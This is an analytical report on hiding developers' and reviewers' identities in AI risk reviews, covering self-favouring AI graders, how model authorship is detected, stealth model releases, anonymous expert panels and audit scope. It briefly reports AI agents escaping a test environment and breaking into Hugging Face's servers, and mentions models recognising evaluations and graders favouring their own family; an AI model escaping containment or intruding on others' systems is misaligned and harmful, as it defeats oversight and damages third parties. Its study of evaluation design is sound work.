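That still doesn't make a model a neutral judge of its own family. It's safer to use graders from other developers, or at least several graders whose scores the evaluator reports separately. In the medical rankings, a model used as the only grader of its own answers would have ranked them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other graders did. As one of eight graders, it would have raised the average by only about 0.15 places. A panel mostly of one developer's models would lose much of this benefit, because graders from the same family also ranked that family's answers higher than outsiders did.

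Evaluators could also try to remove differences in style. Before their test with research proposals, Chae and colleagues had a model that wasn't a grader rewrite them all in a similar style. Rewriting is riskier in a safety test, because the exact wording can be the evidence. If the rewriting model clarified a vague step in an answer about pathogens, or left out a detail that made the answer dangerous, the grader would no longer be judging the system under review.

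## Whether a developer can be hidden at all

A reviewer may still recognise a company after its name has been deleted from a file. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a critic of blind peer review who calls it "review theater" because authors' identities are often impossible to hide. Whether an AI developer can be hidden depends mostly on who is trying to identify it. Software can often identify the company behind a model's output almost without error, while people working unaided seem to do much worse.

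### What gives a developer away

The model itself may reveal its developer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that when researchers asked models who they were, over 90% of each model's replies contained its family name or its developer's. Models rarely gave their exact version, but the family name is enough to tell a reviewer who the developer is. Filtering helps. For example, Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two unnamed models, discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name.

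Style is harder to remove. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the identifying information is in ordinary word choice, since accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer. Accuracy was 73.1% when they kept only formatting such as headings and bullet points.

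By late 2026, identifying the developer of the model behind a text no longer required a specially trained classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed AI models a single story, news article or opinion piece by one of 34 models from 11 developers, and asked which model had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% and 20%, and also recognised the developers of two models released after it. A new model's writing can therefore reveal its developer before release, when most external risk reviews would take place.

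Researchers have identified the models on anonymous leaderboards at similar rates. In the 2025 study of Chatbot Arena's models, simple classifiers could tell most models' answers from other models' with about 95% accuracy. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) used a stronger detector to pick out one model's answer from a pair, where guessing would be right half the time. On questions from the leaderboard's users, the detector was right 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) matched 91% of images to the right model out of 22.

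A reviewer with live access also sees the interface and perhaps the bill. Companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found that the same one-line question was counted as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, apparently because hidden text accompanies every message to Grok. Parikh's method also identified the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, using just 40 one-word answers.

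A single phrase in a risk file could identify the developer, because companies use their own terms. OpenAI calls its safety policy the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind writes about "critical capability levels", and Anthropic has used "AI Safety Levels". Nobody appears to have measured how often such terms identify a developer, but academic papers offer a rough comparison. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name an author of 72% of new papers that cited their authors' own work, and of 42% of papers that did not.

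A model's capabilities and the timing of its review further narrow the list of possible developers. If only three companies have a model that can carry out a certain cyberattack, a successful attack rules out everyone else. A reviewer who receives an unnamed model in the week the press expects a release from a particular company may guess that the company made it, but the guess could be wrong. No one seems to have measured how often either clue identifies the developer.

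### What people can do without help

Sun and colleagues themselves also tried to recognise models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, where chance would give 50%.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026), twenty graduate researchers each read the titles and abstracts of five machine-learning papers and rated how likely each of five experts was to be the author. They ranked the true author first only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A language model given the same kind of task did so 42% of the time. The human figure rests on about 100 judgments, and the other four experts may have looked more plausible than the true author, so it probably doesn't mean that researchers are worse than chance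 in general.

The best evidence on real reviewers comes from three software conferences in 2016. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,819 blind reviews in which reviewers could say whether they thought they knew who had written the paper. Between 74% and 90% of reviews, depending on the conference, contained no correct guess. When reviewers did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Reviewers who called themselves experts on the topic guessed more often than others, but were not significantly more accurate than those who called themselves knowledgeable.

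People reviewing AI systems may well guess the developer more often than these referees guessed authors. Only a handful of companies could have made a leading AI model, compared with the thousands of people who could have written a computer science paper, and many reviewers use those companies' products every day. Reviewers can also paste a transcript into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. A sponsor could forbid this but would have trouble checking, so blinding depends partly on the reviewers' willingness to remain blind.

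### Models released under code names

Some developers already hide their names from the people who try their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in a single month before releasing Llama 4. This shows that a third party can hide developers on a large scale, but some companies could abuse the arrangement by testing many unnamed versions and publishing only the best score. The paper recommends permanently publishing every result.

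OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, also offers "stealth models" from developers who choose to stay anonymous. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an overview by the Chinese technology site GeekPark (极客公园), lists several from 2026. Pony Alpha turned out to be an early version of Zhipu's GLM-5, Hunter Alpha came from Xiaomi, and Elephant Alpha came from Ant Group's AI team.

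Xiaomi's role as the developer of Hunter Alpha stayed hidden for one week. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports that the model appeared on 11 March and that Xiaomi's role became public the following Wednesday. Many people had wrongly thought it was DeepSeek's eagerly awaited next model, and the speculation ended only when Xiaomi confirmed that the model was its own. LexisNexis' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* carries a Reuters report that the model described itself as Chinese and said its training data ended in May 2025, which seemed to fit DeepSeek. The guess was reasonable, especially since a former DeepSeek researcher led the Xiaomi team, according to TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*.

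Ox Alpha, which appeared on 20 August, was less well hidden. The next day an independent tester, Ben Davis, was "99%" sure that it came from Zhipu, according to 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* on a Chinese financial news site. On 25 prompts, its token counts differed from those of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 by a constant 75, and it processed video in the same way as another Zhipu model. Zhipu had not confirmed by 24 August that the model was its own. Davis relied mainly on technical measurements that someone reading transcripts could not have made. When another stealth model, Union Alpha, appeared in September, AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！* reported that some users said it sounded like GPT and others said it was one of Zhipu's GLM models, so at least one group was wrong.

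Code names also keep reviewers from knowing who receives their prompts. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reports that Ox Alpha's unnamed provider kept every prompt. An evaluator would be unwise to send secret test questions about pathogens to a company it can't identify, so an intermediary would have to control what the developer receives and stores.

### How much of the blinding survives

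Suppose a system could equally well come from any of five developers, and every reviewer has to name one. A fraction $k$ of reviewers recognise the developer, and the rest guess at random. The share of correct answers is then

$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{5}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{A-0.2}{0.8}.$$

This is also the reviewers' improvement over guessing, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If 60% of reviewers name the right developer out of five candidates, $k$ is 50%, so the blinding is still half effective. The table applies the formula to the experiments above that had five candidates.

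| Who guesses, and from what | Correct | Improvement over guessing ($k$) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, models' original answers | 97.1% | 96% |
| Classifier, answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 90% |
| Classifier, paraphrased answers | 91.4% | 89% |
| Classifier, summarised answers | 58.1% | 48% |
| Language model, titles and abstracts of papers | 42% | 28% |
| Human researchers, titles and abstracts of papers | 11% | None |

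When Sun and colleagues tried the task themselves, they chose between only two models, so chance was 50% and their improvement over guessing was 20% to 40%. If that carried over to five developers, 60% to 80% of the blinding would remain. This is a rough guide, because five styles may be harder to tell apart than two, and a reviewer spends much longer with a system than someone reading one answer.

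The calculation is simpler when reviewers guess only if they think they know. Few of their correct guesses are then lucky, so if a fraction $g$ guess correctly, roughly $1-g$ of the blinding remains. At the software conferences, the remaining share was 74% to 90%. This could be an overestimate, because some reviewers may have recognised an author without saying so. It could also be an underestimate, because a reviewer whose correct guess is only a weak suspicion is still partly blind.

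Panels are easier to unblind than individuals, because one reviewer can tell the others. At the conference where reviewers guessed correctly most often, 25.6% of reviews contained a correct guess, and most papers had about three reviews. If guesses were independent, at least one of three reviewers would guess correctly for $1-0.744^3$, or about 59%, of papers. The actual figure was 50%, because correct guesses clustered on papers that were easy to recognise. A sponsor could reduce this problem by collecting each reviewer's estimate before the panel talks.

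The 20% baseline also assumes that all five developers are equally likely. If reviewers know that one company commissions 60% of these reviews, they can be right 60% of the time by always naming it, so the formula should use 0.6 as the baseline, giving $(A-0.6)/0.4$. But a reviewer who already thinks there is a 60% chance that the system comes from a certain company is hardly blind.

Partial blinding can still be worth having, as it was in Fox's ecology trial, where many reviewers guessed the authors.

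### Why confident wrong guesses matter

The formula for $k$ counts a reviewer who names the wrong developer as blind. But a reviewer who is confident in that wrong guess will judge the system by another company's record, which can be worse than having no developer in mind.

The error model from earlier shows how much worse. Let $T=S=N=1$, and suppose reviewers know every developer's true average but sometimes have the wrong developer in mind. If the wrong guess is unrelated to either company's record, the average squared distance between the two developers' averages is $2T=2$. The reviewer's error is then

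$$\frac{SN}{S+N}+2T\left(\frac{N}{S+N}\right)^2 = 0.5+0.5 = 1.$$

A blind reviewer who doesn't guess the developer has an error of 0.667, and one who guesses correctly has an error of 0.5. Acting on a guess therefore improves accuracy only if the guess is right more than two-thirds of the time. The conference reviewers who guessed were right often enough to meet that threshold, but the people who thought Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's would have been more accurate if they hadn't guessed.

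Some wrong guesses are also systematic. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the three models that were best at recognising developers attributed at least 89% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies of training their models on Claude's outputs, which could explain the resemblance. Reviewers who made the same mistake would judge these systems by Anthropic's reputation, and adding more reviewers would not help if they all made it.

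At one of the conferences Le Goues and colleagues studied, only 6.8% of papers were accepted when no reviewer guessed an author, compared with 22.3% when at least one guess was correct and 25.0% when all the guesses were wrong. The real authors' fame can't explain the success of papers that reviewers attributed to somebody else. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers associate good work with well-known researchers. The reputations of the people reviewers guessed could also have helped the papers, but the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

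### Masking the developer, and what it costs

Giving reviewers transcripts instead of live access hides the bill, the response times and the technical behaviour that gave Ox Alpha away. The intermediary can also remove any answer in which the model names itself. However, the reviewers cannot follow up on a suspicious answer, and whoever selects the transcripts can influence the verdict. The intermediary could avoid both problems by passing the reviewers' questions to the system and returning the answers, though this would be slower and would leave the model's style intact.

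Instructing a model to write in a different style doesn't help much. Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models to keep their answers under 100 words, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Parikh found that instructing a model to act as a friendly assistant called Ava cut identification by 9 to 16 percentage points, but identification still succeeded 91% of the time when more answers were used. Such instructions can also change the behaviour that reviewers are supposed to judge.

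Paraphrasing the answers afterwards doesn't change the system but, as the table shows, barely lowers a classifier's accuracy. Summarising hides the developer better because it removes more of the text, including details that a risk reviewer may need. These figures are a worst case for hiding the developer, because Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers on the rewritten answers. A person who knows Claude only from its usual phrasing might fail to recognise it after much less rewriting, but nobody seems to have tested this with human experts.

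Redacting the developer's documents removes company names, product names and the vocabulary of its safety policy, but it can't easily remove the subject matter. When reviewers at one of the software conferences explained their guesses, they cited the paper's topic in 75 responses and an obvious reference to earlier work, data or code in only 31. Desai and colleagues found something similar when they asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on a paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked to name an author, it succeeded 76% of the time. Heavier redaction of a risk file would hide the developer better, but would also remove information that the reviewer needs.

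The intermediary can also mix in other developers' systems, so that reviewers can't assume that an unnamed model belongs to the company currently preparing a release. With equal numbers from five developers, that assumption would be right only 20% of the time. Mixing doesn't disguise a model's style, and it adds testing time. If each system takes two weeks to test, five take ten weeks. Familiar public models make poor decoys, because reviewers could recognise them and identify the new system by elimination. Unreleased models would work better, but rival companies would have to agree to supply them.

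Finally, the sponsor can ask reviewers which developer they had in mind, how sure they were and what gave it away. Their answers help measure how well the other precautions worked and show where they failed. At one of the software conferences, 13% of papers attracted 40% of the guesses, so better masking of a few papers could have prevented many of those guesses. Le Goues and colleagues warn that asking can make reviewers think about authors when they otherwise wouldn't, so the sponsor should ask only after reviewers have submitted their risk estimates. The sponsor would also need to combine results from many reviews to learn much about its masking, because five reviewers choosing at random from five developers would make at least two correct guesses about 26% of the time.

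## Hiding the reviewers from the developer and from each other

An expert can defer to an eminent colleague as easily as to a famous company. Panel anonymity, which hides panellists' names from one another, is meant to prevent deference to colleagues. Reviewer anonymity hides their names from the developer or the public, and is meant to protect people who write harsh reports. Both can be easier than disguising an AI model, because a reviewer's estimate may be just a number, with no writing style to recognise.

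### How an anonymous panel works

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes its steps. Each expert reads the same briefing material and, working alone, writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary of where the experts agree and disagree, including the outliers' reasoning, without saying who holds which view. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. The facilitator pools the final estimates, for example by taking their mean or median. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

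The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a quicker variant that lets the experts talk, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The experts investigate the question and make a private first estimate. They then see each other's estimates, discuss them with a moderator, and make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the results mathematically. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they don't have to agree. The organisers can leave names off the first estimates, but experts who then argue on a live call will often reveal which estimate was theirs.

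Hiding reviewers' names from each other can prevent one person's reputation from swaying the group's estimate. In a made-up example, five reviewers privately put the chance that a system would help with a serious cyberattack at 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30%, an average of 10%. The one who said 30% is the most eminent person in the field. If the others know this and each move halfway towards 30%, the average doubles to 20%. If they see only unnamed numbers and everyone moves halfway towards the average, the estimates end up between 6% and 20% but still average 10%.

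So agreement on its own is poor evidence of accuracy. The second round halved the spread without changing the pooled estimate. It would have improved the estimate only if the people furthest from the truth had moved more than the others, perhaps because they noticed a mistake when they read someone else's reasons. Two RAND panellists corrected their calculations this way after an anonymous exchange. If the eminent reviewer does know best, hiding that reviewer's name loses useful information, just as hiding a careful developer's name can.

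### Whether hiding names reduces conformity

Anonymity should weaken deference to senior colleagues and make it less embarrassing to disagree or back down. A 1955 experiment by the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard suggests that it partly works. Participants judged the lengths of lines after learning the wrong answers that others had given. They went along with those answers less often when they responded anonymously than when they were face to face, though some still did. Those who had first written down their own answer conformed much less, so the experiment supports Delphi's private first estimate at least as strongly as it supports anonymity. However, the lengths of lines are easy to compare, and a reviewer who is unsure about a risk has more reason to follow the group.

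*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, cites earlier work to support its claim that Delphi reduces conformity and the influence of status. Murray and colleagues cite evidence that IDEA's discussion phase makes answers more accurate. Neither study compared its AI panel with one whose members could see who had given each estimate, so neither can show what effect anonymity had.

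### Weighting experts by their record

Hiding reviewers' names also hides which of them tend to be right. The classical model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, uses a test, instead of reputation, to judge experts. Besides the real questions, each expert answers "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know but the expert does not. For each one, the expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively.

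These values divide the possible answers into four bands. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the truth falls into them with probabilities $p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05)$. If $s_i$ is the share of the $n$ seed questions where the truth actually fell into band $i$, the mismatch is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The organisers find it by comparing $2nD$ with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Experts could score well on calibration alone by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score $K$, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times K$, and the organisers can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

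Suppose two reviewers each answer 20 seed questions. For the first, the true answers fall into the four bands 2, 8, 9 and 1 times, so $C$ is about 0.83. The second is overconfident, with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3. Six true answers fall outside the second reviewer's ranges, when only about two should, and $C$ is about 0.10. The second reviewer's ranges are narrower, so let $K$ be 2 for the second reviewer and 1 for the first. Multiplying $C$ by $K$ gives 0.83 for the first reviewer and 0.21 for the second, so the first gets 80% of the weight. If the first estimates a 10% chance of more than 100 AI-assisted attacks on hospitals next year and the second estimates a 40% chance, the pooled estimate is 16%, compared with 25% for a simple average.

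This method works on an anonymous panel, because the organisers need only a code number to match each expert's test to their estimates. Good seed questions on AI risk are hard to find. Organisers could ask how often a particular attack gets past a model's safeguards, which they can measure, but an expert who answers that well may be no better at estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a similar obstacle to checking AI risk models, since the catastrophes these models cover haven't happened.

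### Panels that have estimated AI risk

Murray and colleagues used IDEA to turn benchmark results into estimates of risk. They asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a given hacking puzzle from the Cybench benchmark was the hardest an AI model could solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with that model's help. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five puzzles, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to see and discuss each other's estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise their own. The organisers put people from the same employer in different groups, which may have made it easier to disagree with a colleague's view.

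The experts estimated that the models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would raise the criminals' chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues discarded two people's answers after learning in later conversations that the two had misunderstood the question. An organiser who could not contact the experts afterwards might have missed this.

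The experts were judging a hypothetical model, so they had no developer to recognise. The question also assumed that the criminals had full use of the model's capabilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by obtaining its weights. This assumption made the question easier to answer without a developer's name, but it left out how well a company protects its model.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to whole attack scenarios. The experts estimate how many groups would attempt an attack, how often they would try, their chance of success at each step and the damage they would do. Each estimate has a most likely value and a range, and a computer simulation combines the estimates.

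Small biases can add up when a conclusion depends on many estimates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-component fragment of a safety argument. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer had to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. If deference led reviewers to say 99.3% when 98% was justified, they would report 95% confidence in the conclusion instead of about 87%.

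The 272-expert study was much larger and followed Delphi more closely. In three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, experts rated the kinds of AI risk they knew about. They rated the severity of each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the previous answers and anonymous comments from other experts, and could revise their ratings. About 79% of the experts completed all three rounds. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The study counted more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, for example, as a catastrophe.

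Some of the panellists may have worked for organisations with a stake in AI. According to the study, collecting answers anonymously and reporting only totals limited the influence of such interests. This seems only partly right. Anonymity lets people give estimates their employers would dislike, but people who want to protect an employer can skew an anonymous estimate just as easily. The size of the panel was probably a better protection. At least 34 people rated each risk, and with 34 raters, one person answering 0% instead of 20% would lower the average by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4 points on a review panel of five.

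Anonymity also doesn't prevent bias in who joins a panel. The researchers could track responses from 826 of the people they invited, and only 20% of them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered, and the researchers acknowledge that such volunteers may be unusually worried about AI.

### Simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human panel with five simulated experts, all running on the same AI model but given different invented backgrounds. On most questions, the simulated panels' estimates agreed with those of human panels, including Murray and colleagues' panel.

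In another test, the panels predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on a hacking benchmark, given the results of other agents. When the panels knew the names of the agents and the benchmark, their predictions for Cybench had a correlation of 0.97 with the real results. Without the names, it was −0.22. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names rather than the benchmark's description.

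This argument against hiding developers' names is weaker than it looks, because the panels had almost nothing else to go on. They never saw any of the missing agent's work. A panel that knows only the other agents' scores will guess something near their average, which is slightly lower when the missing agent is a strong one, so guesswork alone can produce a negative correlation. A reviewer who has spent two weeks testing a system needs its name much less.

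| Panel | What it knew about the developer | What was anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Nothing, because the AI model was hypothetical | Published estimates, but not the list of experts |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | No particular developer, because experts rated general kinds of risk | Comments shown to other panellists and published results, but not the names of many panellists |
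| Lorenz and Fritz, benchmark test | The agents' names in some conditions but not others | Nothing relevant, because the simulated experts made one round of predictions without feedback |

Hiding simulated experts from one another can't make them independent, because they all run on one model and may share its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using AI models to estimate the risks of AI models is circular, especially as the models become better at recognising evaluations. A simulated panel that knows the developer's name could favour the company that built its model, as some AI graders do.

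### Pressure on reviewers and the people who talk to them

Human reviewers may fear that they will lose access, work or a future job if they write a harsh report, and people do move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang, who led a team at the UK's AI institute, both later worked on safety at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either softened a judgment to get the job, but other evaluators can see that such jobs exist.

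OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and a third safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026. In July, the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had also brought in to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

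OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not disclose the specific reasons.

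The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also write that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material he shared outside the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

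Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has given few details and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. Either way, the dismissals could discourage people from talking to evaluators. An employee who hears that METR's contact lost his job over how he talked to METR may tell the next evaluator less. The three researchers write that their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, though they offer no independent evidence.

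They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. OpenAI did not end the work. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations in a pilot programme. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Nothing public shows that the dismissals caused those restrictions.

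### What reviewer anonymity can protect

Hiding METR's name would not have protected Korbak, who had to know whom he was talking to. Employees with concerns need different protection, such as a trusted third party to receive reports. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for sharing information about AI risks. They also wanted legal protection for people and organisations that disclose a risk in good faith.

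Reviewer anonymity works for outside experts who read a risk file or score transcripts, because an intermediary can pass on their judgments without their names, as SciPinion does. An organisation whose staff work in the developer's offices can't be anonymous to the developer. It could leave individual authors' names off its report, which might protect their job prospects, but a developer that disliked the report could still refuse to invite the organisation back.

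A determined developer might also work out who a hidden reviewer is. Few people are qualified to judge whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen, and AI models can often identify who wrote an anonymous research paper. A long written review would be easier to trace than a set of scores.

Trials at two medical journals have tested what happens when reviewers lose their anonymity. In a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, published in 1999, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues asked some reviewers to let the authors learn their names. This did not significantly change the quality of the reviews or their recommendations, but it made people more likely to decline. In a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, published in 2000, Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues found that signed reviews were more courteous and somewhat better than unsigned ones, but also more likely to recommend publication.

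The greater leniency in Walsh's trial could mean that signing made reviewers timid, or that it stopped them from being needlessly harsh. The trial included only people willing to sign, so it left out those most afraid to. Reviewers of AI systems often have more at stake than journal referees, so signing could affect their reviews more than it did at either journal.

### What readers lose

Readers can't easily check whether an anonymous reviewer is competent or has a conflict of interest. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every report on an AI evaluation include a standard set of facts about how it was done. An audit card would describe the auditors' expertise and background, how the sponsor selected and paid them, and what access they had to the system. These facts are meant to help readers judge how far to trust the auditors and which biases might have affected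 their work.

Existing evaluation reports often leave out the evaluators' background, selection and pay. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by outside organisations and some by the developers themselves. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Staufer and colleagues scored only three reports as giving any information about how evaluators were selected or paid, and none as covering this thoroughly.

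Audit cards don't have to name every auditor. Staufer and colleagues accept that a report can anonymise or combine details of the auditors' backgrounds to protect their privacy. It might say that the reviewers were two virologists and a security engineer, none of whom had worked for an AI developer in the past three years. Readers would then have to trust whoever wrote that description, so a named intermediary should check it.

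Another compromise is to publish the reviewers' names without linking them to individual estimates. Murray and colleagues did this, and so did the 272-expert study for panellists who agreed to be named. Readers can look up the panellists' qualifications and employers, and no one has to defend an unpopular estimate in public. The protection is weaker on small panels, where colleagues may guess who said what. It also fails when everyone agrees, because if all the published estimates are above 20%, the developer knows that every person on the list gave a high one.

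Readers of such a list still can't tell whether the panellists with ties to AI developers gave the lowest estimates. The intermediary could publish separate results for those with and without ties. If five of 12 panellists had worked for AI developers, it could give the median estimate of those five beside the median of the other seven. If only one person had such ties, this would reveal that person's estimate, so the intermediary could instead say whether excluding that person would change the panel's verdict.

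## What a reviewer cannot judge without knowing the developer

Much of the risk from an AI system depends on how the company running it protects the model's weights, which safeguards the company uses, and whether it would shut the system down if something went wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know which company it is may be unable to judge these things. This is the best argument against blinding, though it applies to some risk questions much more than to others.

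### What a test of one model can miss

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" when auditors examine one part of a company's work and treat the result as a verdict on the whole. The paper describes four ways this can happen.

An auditor may test only the most visible system. A company also has research models and internal tools, some with broader permissions than the public product, so a well-controlled public chatbot doesn't show that an unreleased model is equally well controlled. And if the company connects the model to a new tool or loosens a filter after the test, the result no longer applies to the system people are using.

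A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm as part of an agent that chains many actions. A company that protects its public product well can also secure its model weights poorly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. At least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They define four levels of assurance. Even the lowest, which takes a few weeks, includes an organisation chart and interviews with key staff. The second takes months and adds records of past decisions, and the highest includes unannounced inspections. Auditors probably could not interview a company's staff without learning which company it is.

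Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI companies, so they have some stake in the case for deep audits. Their argument also does not by itself make the case against blinding, because abstraction errors come from looking at too little, and a reviewer who knows the company's name can still make all four. Someone who tests Google's public chatbot learns nothing about Google's unreleased models from the word "Google". The name helps only if it leads the reviewer to other facts, for example in news reports or earlier reviews.

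### Which questions a reviewer can answer blind

Reviewers can answer some questions from the material alone. If a virologist reads a transcript in which a model solves a problem with growing a pathogen, the advice is equally useful whichever company built the model. Measuring a model's abilities doesn't require the company's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two DeepSeek models that METR ran without the company's involvement. METR knew whose models they were, but it could have run the same kind of test on an unnamed model.

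A blind reviewer can answer other questions only in part. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't do serious damage because staff check everything it does. The reviewer can judge whether those checks would prevent serious damage, but not whether staff actually carry them out.

The reviewer can still give two estimates, one for each case. Let $r_1$ be the risk if the company does what it promises, $r_0$ the risk if it doesn't, and $q$ the probability that it does. The overall risk is then

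$$r = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0.$$

Suppose a blind reviewer estimates that the risk is 1% if the company keeps its promise ($r_1$) and 20% if it doesn't ($r_0$). The overall risk is then 2.9% for a company that is 90% likely to keep its promise and 10.5% for one that is 50% likely to. Someone who knows the company can estimate that likelihood, $q$. If the reviewer's two estimates are close together, the company's reliability hardly affects the overall risk.

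Whether a company will carry out its plan to shut down a dangerous system is a question about $q$ itself. The written plan is weak evidence that it will, because promising to shut a system down is much easier than doing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger limits. A reviewer who read a new pledge from one of these companies without knowing whose it was could easily trust it too much.

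| Question | Can a reviewer answer it blind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does this transcript give real help with a weapon? | Yes | The evidence is in the transcript |
| How often does this attack get past the safeguards? | Yes, for the version tested | The reviewer can count |
| Does the safety argument establish its conclusion? | Partly | The reviewer can check the logic, but not every premise |
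| Are the model's weights secure? | Partly | The reviewer can judge the design, but not whether staff follow it |
| Will the company carry out its shutdown plan? | No | The answer depends on the company's incentives, leadership and record |
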